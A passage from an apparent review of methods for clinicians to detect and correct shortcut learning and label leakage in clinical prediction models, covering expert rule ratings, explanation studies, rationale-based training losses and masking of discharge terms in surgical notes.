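Here $c_k$ is the weight the model gives to rule $k$, $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the rule's two ranks, and $s_k$ is the spread of the clinicians' ratings. Suppose two rules each have a rank difference of 40, but the spread is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The penalty multiplies their weights by 80 and 40, so it penalizes the first rule more heavily because the clinicians agree more about it. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the clinicians' ratings get relative to the data. At zero the ratings have no effect, and at very high values the model keeps only rules whose two ranks are equal.

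In their main experiment, Gennatas and colleagues used a blunter version that deleted the rules with the largest disagreements. This lowered AUROC on test patients from the original database. They also tested the model on a rebuilt version of the database, in which some values for the same patients had changed, and on new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Deleting the most disputed rules raised AUROC on both, although keeping only the 53 least disputed rules lowered it again. A model limited to rules with little disagreement reached its best performance on the rebuilt data with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for a model with all the rules.

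The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the rebuilt data. This makes $\lambda$ hard to choose. A hospital that tunes it on patients from the same source as the training data will find that the best value is zero and conclude that its clinicians have nothing to add. To tune it properly, the hospital needs records from another hospital or a later period, and Gennatas and colleagues had data from only one hospital.

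The method is well suited to finding patterns like the asthma link, where the records show a low risk and clinicians expect a high one. It would miss most leakage. For example, clinicians would rate patients with a code for brain death as the most likely to die, which matches the records, so the method would not penalize the rule. It also penalizes rules that are right when clinicians are wrong, such as those for urea and bilirubin.

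Time limits how many rules clinicians can rate. RuleFit started from about 2,000 rules, and Gennatas and colleagues thought that rating all of them might give better results. Their clinicians took about 20 seconds a rule, so this would take each person 11 hours. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, which describes a later warning system for intensive care, used statistical methods to reduce 3,198 rules to 389 before experts evaluated them.

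Clinicians can also rewrite a rule instead of rating it. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts reviewed machine-learned rules for spotting outpatients who were getting worse, and suggested changes and new kinds of alert. The researchers could test only one suggestion on their data, which was to add a condition to one rule. This raised the rule's precision and lowered its recall, as they expected.

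| Format | What clinicians see | What they answer | Effort | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs before training (Roe and colleagues) | Candidate patterns found in the records | Relevant or not | 3 reviewers, 753 patterns | Relevant inputs that the model uses in the wrong way |
| Reviewing the strongest inputs (Zhang and colleagues) | Inputs with the largest SHAP values | Keep or drop | 3 clinicians, usually up to 3 rounds per disease | Relevant inputs that give away the answer |
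| Ranking groups by risk (Gennatas and colleagues) | Descriptions of patient groups, without their death rates | Risk on a five-point scale | 15 clinicians, 126 rules, 41 minutes each | Giveaways that clinicians also expect to predict death |

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A review of a trained model works only if clinicians can recognise bad patterns. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to judging explanations of medical AI, takes the usual view that explanations can help people identify bias, for example by showing that a model gives too much weight to race or age. Whether explanations help clinicians do this depends on the kind they get.

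An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces its reader. Suppose a model predicts that the invented spine patient will go home because the note contains "home tomorrow". An explanation that cites controlled pain and a walk to the door is plausible but unfaithful. A surgeon would approve it, and the model would keep relying on the giveaway. If a model reacts to stray spaces, a faithful explanation would look absurd, and the surgeon might blame the explanation instead of the model.

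Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about explanations for a model that read admission notes and predicted death in hospital. Each clinician saw four types:

- *LIME* hides or changes words in the note, watches how the prediction moves, and highlights the words that seem to matter.
- *Attention highlights* mark the words to which the model's internal weights give most emphasis.
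- *Similar patients* shows three past patients whose notes resemble this one and who had the outcome the model predicts.
- *Free-text rationales* are short written reasons for and against the prediction.

Fifteen clinicians ranked the free-text rationales first, 12 chose LIME, and none chose attention highlights. But the rationales came from GPT-4, not the prediction model. The researchers gave GPT-4 the note and the prediction and asked for the top three reasons on each side. GPT-4 had no access to the prediction model's internal workings, so it could only suggest why such a prediction might be sensible.

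Attention highlights were the only type of explanation taken directly from inside the model, and 21 of the 32 clinicians complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. The model may have been paying attention to meaningless words, or attention weights may be a poor guide to what affects a prediction. The survey's results don't show which. Fifteen clinicians called the rationales accurate, but Hou and Wang counted an explanation as accurate when it matched what clinicians expected, which measures plausibility.

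The clinicians should have been somewhat wary of the model, because it classified about 88% of test patients correctly, while predicting survival for everyone would have scored about 90%. The survey did not test whether clinicians could catch a bad pattern, since the researchers had screened the examples to remove explanations that were obviously wrong or irrelevant.

### Do explanations expose a biased model?

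Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this directly by showing clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. As The Hospitalist reports, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

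The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), predictions from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

This is strong evidence that explanations do not protect clinicians who use a biased model to treat patients, but weaker evidence about clinicians who review a model before anyone uses it. The participants were trying to diagnose one patient at a time, whereas a reviewer is looking for faults and can compare many predictions. An image can also show which area influenced a prediction without showing how the model interpreted it, so a written list of inputs might have worked better.

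Explanations often add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Reviewers looking for faults may still miss a shortcut if they don't know what it looks like. Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial signals in training images so that they knew which shortcuts their models had learned. They then tested whether explanations would reveal a signal to someone who did not already suspect it. Feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation failed, especially when the signal was hard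 to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a planted signal in models that did not use it, so a reviewer could try to remove a shortcut the model had never learned.

These results concern images and may not carry over unchanged to notes. A phrase like "home tomorrow" is easier to notice than a faint blur. But a note's style is more like the blur, because it affects the whole document and no single word stands out.

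The breathing-tube problem is the best evidence on the other side. The 15 clinicians rated each group's risk themselves, and comparing their ratings with the records pointed to the fault, even though none of them suspected that the oxygen values were a proxy for a tube. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, by contrast, the clinicians saw the model's answer while deciding. It seems wise to record what clinicians expect before showing them what a model does, although no study has compared the two orders on the same model.

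### Changing the input and watching the output

Once someone suspects that a model uses a pattern, researchers can test this without relying on an explanation by removing the pattern from the input and checking whether the prediction changes. Sakib and colleagues did this by deleting mentions of alcohol. In the three-word note "Comfortable. Home tomorrow.", deleting the last two words would lower the predicted chance of going home from 0.80 to 0.26. This would show that the model uses the phrase, whatever a clinician thinks of the explanation.

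Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both this kind of test and the search for patterns worth testing. They used ordinary English text, not clinical notes. In their main task, a model judges how two sentences are related, as in the BERT demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues.

A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers run the code on the training data and keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label, checking each one on a separate part of the data. They then look at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the model still tends to give these examples the pattern's label, the pattern goes on to the final test.

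For that test, a language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the predicted probability of the associated label falls significantly, the researchers conclude that the model being tested was using the pattern. In a check of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

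BERT used nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical checks on the data, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, used six. One pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither model relied on it. Models therefore don't always use the patterns in their training data, and clinicians who review only the data may spend time on problems the model doesn't have.

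Rewriting inputs to test a model would be harder with clinical notes. A rewrite can remove "never" from two contradictory sentences without resolving the contradiction, but removing "asthma" from a note makes it describe a different patient, for whom the correct prediction may also be different. The test would show that the model uses asthma, but not that it shouldn't. Clinicians who know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients would still have to judge that, as they would for any other pattern that software finds a model using.

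Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge three limits of their method. It finds only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would detect exclamation marks and typos but not an anxious tone. A rewrite can't keep the rest of the text fixed. When several patterns occur together, the rewrite removes them all, so the measured effect may overstate what any one of them contributes.

### Features inside large models

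All these methods describe a model by its inputs. Researchers have also begun to look for meaningful units inside the model, which could in principle give clinicians something better to judge than single words. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. The autoencoder translates this list into a longer one in which only a few entries are active at a time. These entries are called features, and many respond to a recognisable subject, such as kidney stones.

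In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched for such features in 11 openly available models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model, using the billing codes on each summary as labels, and in every model they found features that separated 17 broad groups of disease. In the five Qwen models, artificially strengthening the internal signal for the correct group raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points, so the models appear to use these signals. The effect was much smaller in the six Gemma models, and indistinguishable from zero in two of them.

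In the study, two clinical raters, a senior resident in orthopaedic surgery and a junior medical student, compared pairs of answers to health questions without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer whichever answer came with stronger activity in the relevant features. The prediction was right for 56% of all pairs, which could be chance, and for 76% of the quarter of pairs that differed most in activity. The raters saw only the answers, not the features, and nobody asked them whether a model should use those features.

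*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) is a study of software that searches medical literature. Five medical experts read a short description of a feature and a passage of text, and said whether the feature would respond to that passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 features. This is a useful check on faithfulness, because a description that predicts a feature's behaviour must be at least partly true. The test was favourable, though, because the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 that were easiest to interpret.

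The experts did not say whether any of these features should count, but one example in the study shows why that would be worth asking. In a search for how kidney stones affect quality of life, a feature labelled "pandemic impact" helped rank the best passage first. Although the result was right, a clinician might well object to the use of that feature, or suspect that its label was wrong.

Clinicians have checked what some features mean and compared answers that came with different levels of feature activity, but they do not seem to have decided yet which features a clinical language model may use. *MedSAE* (2025), which examined features in a model that links medical images to text, concluded that experts still needed to assess the features' clinical relevance and safety.

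If clinicians approved or rejected a model's features one at a time, most of their decisions could stop applying the next time someone extracted the features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) used an autoencoder to extract features from a small model of patient records. When they repeated the process with different random seeds, only 21% of the features reappeared.

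## Training on the evidence clinicians highlight

A clinician's highlight marks text in a note, not a model's internal features, so it remains usable when someone retrains the model. The highlighted words are called a *rationale*, the reason a person gives for the document's label. For the invented spine patient, who went home the next day, a surgeon might highlight "Walked to the door with one nurse" and leave "Likely home tomorrow" unmarked.

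Researchers have put rationales into training in three main ways:

- *As extra training examples.* They cut out the highlighted words and add them to the training data as a short document with the same label. The model then also learns from "Walked to the door with one nurse" on its own, labelled "went home".
- *As word-level labels.* They give the model a second task, which is to predict for every word whether the surgeon highlighted it. Training reduces the errors on both tasks together.
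- *As a target for attention or gradients.* Attention is the emphasis that the model's internal weights give to each word, and a gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when an input changes slightly. The researchers add a penalty if the attention falls outside the highlight, or if the prediction is sensitive to words that someone has marked as irrelevant.

Only the gradient penalty directly limits how much the prediction depends on a word. When given extra examples, the model still trains on whole notes that contain "home tomorrow", so it can keep using the phrase. Word-level labels can teach it to recognise the surgeon's highlights without using them in its predictions. Correcting the attention weights may not change what the model relies on, since the weights may not faithfully explain its predictions.

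### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the gradient penalty. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which normally measures only prediction error. They add a second part:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\log p_n}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}}$$

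Here $p_n$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of note $n$, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability it gives to label $k$. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked word $d$ of that note as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures the model's sensitivity to the word, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also has a standard term that keeps the model's weights small.

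As an example, a tiny model reads only the words "walked" and "tomorrow". It adds a fixed number to the weights of the words present and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the patient goes home. With two possible outcomes, the derivative for a word is its weight times $(1-2p)$. The table compares two versions of the model on a patient who went home. A surgeon has marked "tomorrow" as irrelevant, and $\lambda$ is set to 1.

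| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "walked" | 1 | 2 |
| Weight of "tomorrow" | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted chance of going home | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prediction error, $-\log p$ | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on "tomorrow" | (2 × −0.6)² = 1.44 | (1 × −0.6)² = 0.36 |
| Total loss | 1.66 | 0.58 |

Ordinary training does not favour either version, because their predictions are identical. Adding the penalty gives B the lower loss, and putting all the weight on "walked" would reduce the loss further, to 0.22.

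Ross and colleagues chose to reduce a model's sensitivity to irrelevant inputs instead of increasing its sensitivity to relevant ones. Nobody knows in advance how sensitive a model should be to a relevant word, and the right sensitivity is often small when the model is already sure of its answer.

As in Gennatas and colleagues' method, tuning $\lambda$ on records from the same source would favour no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. They found that setting $\lambda$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

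To test the method, the researchers added a grey patch to a corner of each picture in a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, the network scored about 96%, as well as it would have on pictures without patches.

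Clinicians may need to mark only a small share of the training examples. On tiny artificial images that two rules could classify equally well, the researchers had to mark about 5% of the training images to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty marked images (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows beforehand which inputs are wrong, Ross and colleagues train a series of models and penalise each new one for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then choose among models that are similarly accurate for different reasons. On the digits with patches, the second model in the series recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking which inputs were wrong, but no expert took part in the experiment.

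### Correcting the answer and the reason

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, collect the marks while the model is learning. Their software selects an example, usually one the model is unsure about, and shows the user both the prediction and the words or image areas that influenced it most. The user's response depends on what is wrong:

- If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label.
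- If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.
- If both are right, the user does nothing.

The software turns these marks into *counterexamples*, which are copies of the example that keep its label but change the marked part. For the spine note, it would add copies labelled "went home" in which other words replace "home tomorrow". These copies make the phrase a less reliable clue in the training data, so the retrained model is less likely to use it. Unlike the gradient penalty, this works with any type of model.

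Teso and Kersting tested the method on pictures of clothes with the same kind of misleading patch. Without corrections, the network scored 98% on the training pictures and 48% on the test pictures. One counterexample per picture raised the test score to 82%, and five raised it to 86%, while the training score fell to 92%. The gradient penalty reached 85% on the test. These figures are probably optimistic, because a program simulated the user and marked every wrong area without error.

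The only human participants were 17 students in a small study of trust, who watched a model learn but did not correct it. After seeing predictions alone, 35% thought the model had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when explanations showed the correct rule and fell to 12% when they showed a wrong one, although the predictions were the same each time.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the approach to a naturally occurring shortcut. A network identified diseased sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy, but explanations showed that it was relying on the gel under the leaves. Penalising this lowered accuracy to 95%, so the correction would have looked like a mistake on the ordinary test alone. When the researchers replaced the background in the test images with a neutral average, the original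 network dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%.

Clinicians usually highlight what a model should use, but they can also mark what it should ignore. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on clothing pictures with planted patches. The network's explanations overlapped more with the clothes when the feedback marked the patches (a score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect) than when it marked the clothes (0.44) or when there was no feedback (0.27). Both kinds of feedback reduced accuracy by about two points. If the same holds for notes, a surgeon with little time should strike out "home tomorrow" before highlighting the walk to the door.

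### The largest test on clinical text

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 99,125 rationales and 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Pathology reports describe what a laboratory found in a tissue sample. The models had to identify where in the body the cancer began, choosing from 69 sites.

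The highlights came from routine quality control. Software at the registries codes a report automatically if its confidence is high enough, and cancer data specialists check about 10% of these reports. When a specialist disagreed with the software's first choice, they entered the correct site and highlighted the words that supported it. The average highlight was 14 words long and covered about 4% of the report.

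Metzner and colleagues trained Clinical Longformer, a small language model pretrained on clinical text, and a second model that added an attention mechanism to weigh phrases as well as single words. They trained each on 87,252 reports, then added 96,679 rationales as extra examples. As a control, they added the same number of further labelled reports instead. Every model then classified 22,012 full reports without highlights.

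They measured accuracy and *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the individual cancer sites. Macro F1 therefore gives a rare cancer as much weight as breast cancer, which made up 29% of the training reports.

| Training data | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Second model: accuracy | Second model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
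| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and as many further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Training with rationales helped the basic model classify about 66 more test reports correctly, a gain that could be due to chance, compared with about 400 more when it trained on additional reports. The rationales helped the second model more, raising its macro F1 about 70% as much as additional reports did, even though each rationale had only 14 words and each report had several hundred.

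Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if the goal is accuracy. But they compared equal numbers of items, not equal hours of work. Someone who has just read a report to correct its label can highlight a phrase with little extra effort, while adding a new label means reading another report. Metzner and colleagues also agree with earlier researchers that collecting labels and highlights together gives the best return.

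Adding small numbers of rationales did not reliably improve performance. When the researchers added only 100, 500 or 1,000 for common cancers, overall performance mostly fell. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 was 0.521 without rationales, 0.522 with 100, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000.

In preliminary tests on a slightly different split of the data, word-level labels did worst, lowering the basic model's macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525. Using the highlights as extra examples raised it to 0.562, and using them as an attention mask raised it to 0.573. Metzner and colleagues still chose extra examples, because the second model reached 0.592 with them. The mask required an additional attention layer, which may explain some of its gain, since the second model scored 0.582 without any highlights.

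When the researchers deleted the highlighted words from the training reports, accuracy fell only from 0.885 to 0.881 for the basic model and stayed at 0.900 for the second. Training on the highlights alone gave accuracies of 0.801 and 0.780, respectively. The rest of a report evidently contains enough to identify the cancer site, but the experiment can't show whether the models used other good evidence or habits of the laboratory that wrote the report.

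The study measures accuracy, not protection from shortcuts. All three registries supplied both training and test reports, so a shortcut based on one laboratory's wording would have helped in both. The specialists also gave reasons only where the software was wrong, whereas Teso and Kersting ask for reasons when the answer is right but the reason is wrong, which is where a shortcut goes unnoticed. The highlights came from cancer data specialists looking for the site of a tumour, and they may be a poor guide to what treating doctors would highlight for a harder question, such as who will recover quickly.

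### Scoring a highlight

Some highlights are careless or incomplete, so Metzner and colleagues tried to filter out the poor ones automatically. They used *sufficiency*, which measures how well the highlighted words alone reproduce the model's prediction. A companion measure, *comprehensiveness*, is how far the prediction falls when someone deletes the highlighted words:

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1-\max(0,\;p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{highlight only}})$$

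$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\;p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{highlight deleted}})$$

Each $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicts from the full text. For the note "Comfortable. Home tomorrow.", the model gave a 0.80 chance of going home. It would give 0.74 for "Home tomorrow" alone and 0.26 for "Comfortable" alone.

| Highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
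| Home tomorrow | 1 − (0.80 − 0.74) = 0.94 | 0.80 − 0.26 = 0.54 |
| Comfortable | 1 − (0.80 − 0.26) = 0.46 | 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 |

A surgeon who considers "home tomorrow" a giveaway would highlight "comfortable" instead, and that highlight would score low on both measures because the scores measure how closely a highlight matches what the model already does. A strict filter would therefore discard the surgeon's correction and keep the giveaway.

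Filtering gave inconsistent results on the pathology reports. Dropping the 2,503 rationales with a sufficiency of 0.2 or less raised the basic model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but the second model's only from 0.617 to 0.620. With a stricter cut-off of 0.817, which removed about 16% of the rationales, the second model scored 0.610, worse than with no filter.

One reason is that sufficiency depends on the model's confidence as well as on the highlight. Scores were higher for common cancers, probably because the models had seen more examples of them. The strict filter kept 95% of the rationales for breast cancer but only 70% of those for pancreatic cancer, so it partly selected for common cancers.

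The score also depends on how the model is trained and when during training the score is measured. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) explains that a model trained on whole texts tends to underestimate a highlight's value because it is not used to isolated fragments, while a model adapted to fragments tends to overestimate it. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled.

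*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether sufficiency identifies useful rationales, using six datasets of ordinary text. Good sufficiency scores did not predict that training on the rationales would improve a model.

### Evidence for billing codes

Professional medical coders already look for evidence in their work, because hospitals must justify the codes on their bills. In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had coders highlight this evidence in intensive care records, then trained a model to direct its attention to the highlighted text. With 242 highlighted charts, the overlap between the model's attention and the coders' highlights rose from an F1 of 32.0 to 36.8 (out of 100). The F1 for the predicted codes barely changed, from 58.3 to 58.1. The training data also included 47,719 records without highlights, so 242 charts were unlikely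 to affect code prediction much.

Greater overlap with the highlights makes the model's evidence more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. The highlights may still be worth paying for if a hospital mainly wants evidence for people to check. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) found that training on highlights produced more exact matches with the coders' evidence. A method that did not train on highlights came close, but researchers still needed some highlights to set the minimum score for a word to count as evidence.

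Text that coders leave unmarked may still be relevant. For inpatient charts, Cheng and colleagues asked coders to highlight sufficient evidence for each code, so the coders could skip equally good evidence elsewhere. If an engineer treated everything outside the highlights as irrelevant, Ross and colleagues' loss would penalize the model for using a second, equally good mention of the disease.

Short pieces of evidence can help much more than the pathology study suggests. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 200,000 short phrases, each paired with its billing code, and only 248 full documents. It scored an F1 of 67.3 on one benchmark and 57.2 on another. The same model trained on about 120,000 full documents scored 47.9 and 47.0.

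The likely reason is that there are about 70,000 codes, many of which rarely or never appear in the training documents. A phrase paired with a rare code teaches the model something new, whereas Metzner and colleagues' models already had 87,252 reports for 69 cancer sites. The comparison also favours the phrases, because many codes on the full documents were based on notes missing from the dataset. When the researchers added evidence extracted by another language model to the full documents, the scores rose to 53.6 and 55.7. Most of the short phrases also came from a language model or official code lists, so the results are evidence for training on short phrases, but not for asking clinicians to highlight them.

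### Testing highlights on unfamiliar data

No study of clinical text appears to have trained a model on highlights and then tested it at a hospital or registry that supplied none of the training data. The billing-code study, for example, took some of its training documents from each of the two benchmarks it used for testing.

Experiments on ordinary text suggest that highlights might help more when a model is used at a new site. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models to give importance to the same words as people did, and tested them on two tasks and six datasets. This had little effect on data like the training data, but could greatly improve results on unfamiliar data. Kamp and colleagues' later results are less encouraging. Attention targets helped BERT when it was trained on arguments about some topics and tested on others, but their effect varied between tasks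 and models.

A clinical version of this test would be fairly simple. Researchers would train one model with highlights from one hospital and another without them, then compare the two on notes from a second hospital. The highlights published by Cheng and colleagues all come from one hospital in Boston. The second hospital would need to supply only labelled notes, since models use highlights only in training.

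## Removing inputs that clinicians reject

Clinicians can delete rejected words from the notes before the model is trained, as a surgeon might with "home tomorrow." This is blunter than using highlights and penalties, which leave the words in the notes and only discourage the model from using them.

### Masking the words that announce a discharge

Cho and colleagues did this in AuditBERT-Discharge, their model for predicting who will go home the day after spine surgery. Of its 1,956 operations, 438 (22%) led to a next-day discharge. The procedure has four steps:

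1. Train BioClinicalBERT on the notes as they are.
2. Compute SHAP values for the words in the training notes, and average their size across notes.
3. Find the words that score near the top and also appear on a list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". Replace them with a mask symbol, which keeps a word's place but hides the word.
4. Train an identical model on the masked notes.

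In the study's example, masking changes "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" to "Likely home ■ if pain controlled" (■ stands for the mask symbol), but a reader can still guess the plan.

| | Trained on original notes | Trained on masked notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the original model correctly identified 68 and raised about 43 false alarms, while the retrained model identified 57 and raised about 29. SHAP values also shifted from discharge terms towards descriptions of the patient's condition. Cho and colleagues consider the lower AUROC acceptable because the giveaways had inflated the earlier figure. But AUROC would also fall if the masking had removed useful evidence.

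### Other explanations for the result

The obvious control is to mask the same number of randomly chosen words and retrain the model. If the Brier score improved just as much, the choice of discharge words would not explain the improvement. Cho and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not run this control.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) test attribution methods by masking the words each method scores highest, retraining the model, and checking whether performance falls further than it does after random masking. They point out that one round may not be enough. If two phrases indicate the same answer, the model may use only one, so only that one gets a high score. Once it is masked, the retrained model can switch to the other. Unlike Cho and colleagues, who masked once, they therefore recompute the scores after each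 round. On long hospital notes about diabetes, one of their attribution methods beat random masking only when they recomputed the scores.

The retrained model may have learned to predict discharge from the mask symbol, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented training data, 90% of patients with "home tomorrow" in their notes went home the next day. If the symbol replaces "tomorrow" in all those notes, 90% of patients with "home ■" went home the next day, and the model can learn that pattern instead. But Cho and colleagues masked only the training notes, so the symbol never appears in the test notes. A model that relied on it would predict fewer discharges there, as the retrained model did. The drop may therefore come from the missing symbol rather than from greater reliance on signs of recovery.

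The test notes still contain phrases like "home tomorrow", so the AUROC of 0.85 also doesn't measure how well the model would predict before a surgeon has written down a plan.

The way the researchers selected notes may even have created part of the shortcut. For patients who left the day after surgery, they kept the notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards. If a patient left on the fifth day after surgery, they would keep the notes up to the third day but drop the fourth day's note, where a surgeon would write "home tomorrow". The phrase would then remain mainly in the notes of patients who left early. The presence of notes from the second or third day would also be enough to identify a long stay.

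*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common leak of this kind, where researchers draw positive and negative cases from different parts of the hospital stay. Cho and colleagues elsewhere describe their input as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid most of the problem, but their stated rules allow later notes. Using the same cut-off for every patient, such as 8 pm on the day of surgery, would solve the problem.

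An earlier study of the same operations shows that an improved Brier score can be misleading. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) combined the notes with tabular data. After masking, all three of its tree-based models predicted at the usual cut-off of 0.5 that no patient would go home the next day. Before masking, the best of them had found 82% of the patients who did. That model's AUROC hardly changed (0.92 to 0.91), so a lower cut-off could have recovered many of these patients.

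That model's Brier score improved from 0.09 to 0.02, but a difference in how many patients went home the next day could account for the whole improvement. The reported precision implies that about 4% did in the masked comparison, against 22% in the unmasked one. Predicting the average risk for every patient would score 0.17 in the unmasked comparison and 0.04 in the masked one.

### Planning or leakage?

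AuditBERT-Discharge can mask only words that are already on the list, so SHAP can only shorten the list. A high-scoring word that nobody had thought to list, such as the name of Dr K's template, would stay in the notes. Two of the researchers work in a neurosurgery department, but the study describes no step in which clinicians separated legitimate discharge planning from leakage. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may cover both.

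A fixed list of terms to remove is safer when those terms can only appear after the outcome. *MedGate-Fusion* (2026), a model of stroke risk, masks terms from a dictionary to help keep information from after a stroke out of its inputs. A note about stroke rehabilitation, for example, shows that the stroke has already happened. The diagnosis codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied are an equally clear case, because staff finalise them after discharge. A surgeon's "likely home tomorrow", by contrast, is already in the record when the model makes its prediction.

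*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that a ban on information from the future is too simple, and that some leakage is appropriate. A bed manager who asks at 8 pm how many beds will be free tomorrow should be able to use the surgeons' plans, even though those plans are no help to the surgeons who made them. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) similarly argues that models help with individual patients only if they add insight instead of predicting the clinician's next step.

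A keep-or-drop review of single words, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, could not settle this. Reviewers would have to read whole sentences and answer questions such as these:

- Who will act on the prediction, and at what hour?
- Had someone already decided on the discharge when the author wrote this sentence?
- Does the sentence also describe the patient? "If pain controlled" states a condition the patient has to meet, and a surgeon might keep it while striking out the forecast.
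- Does the word mean something else here, as in "lives at home" or "scan tomorrow"?
- What else in the note reveals the same plan, such as a prescription for tablets to take home?

Software can help with some of these. In their earlier study, Cho and colleagues masked "tomorrow" only when it appeared with words such as "discharge" or "go home". Finding everything else that reveals the plan is much harder.

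### Why deletion can fail

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to remove signs of race from nurses' notes on 28,032 patients in Boston and 29,807 in New York. All the patients had described themselves as Black or white. The researchers trained a simple model to predict race from the notes, read through its most predictive words, and deleted those that stated race outright, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that were proxies for race.

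Models trained on the redacted notes could still tell Black and white patients apart, with AUROCs of up to 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When the researchers deleted the 25 most predictive remaining words for each race, the Boston figure fell only to 0.73.

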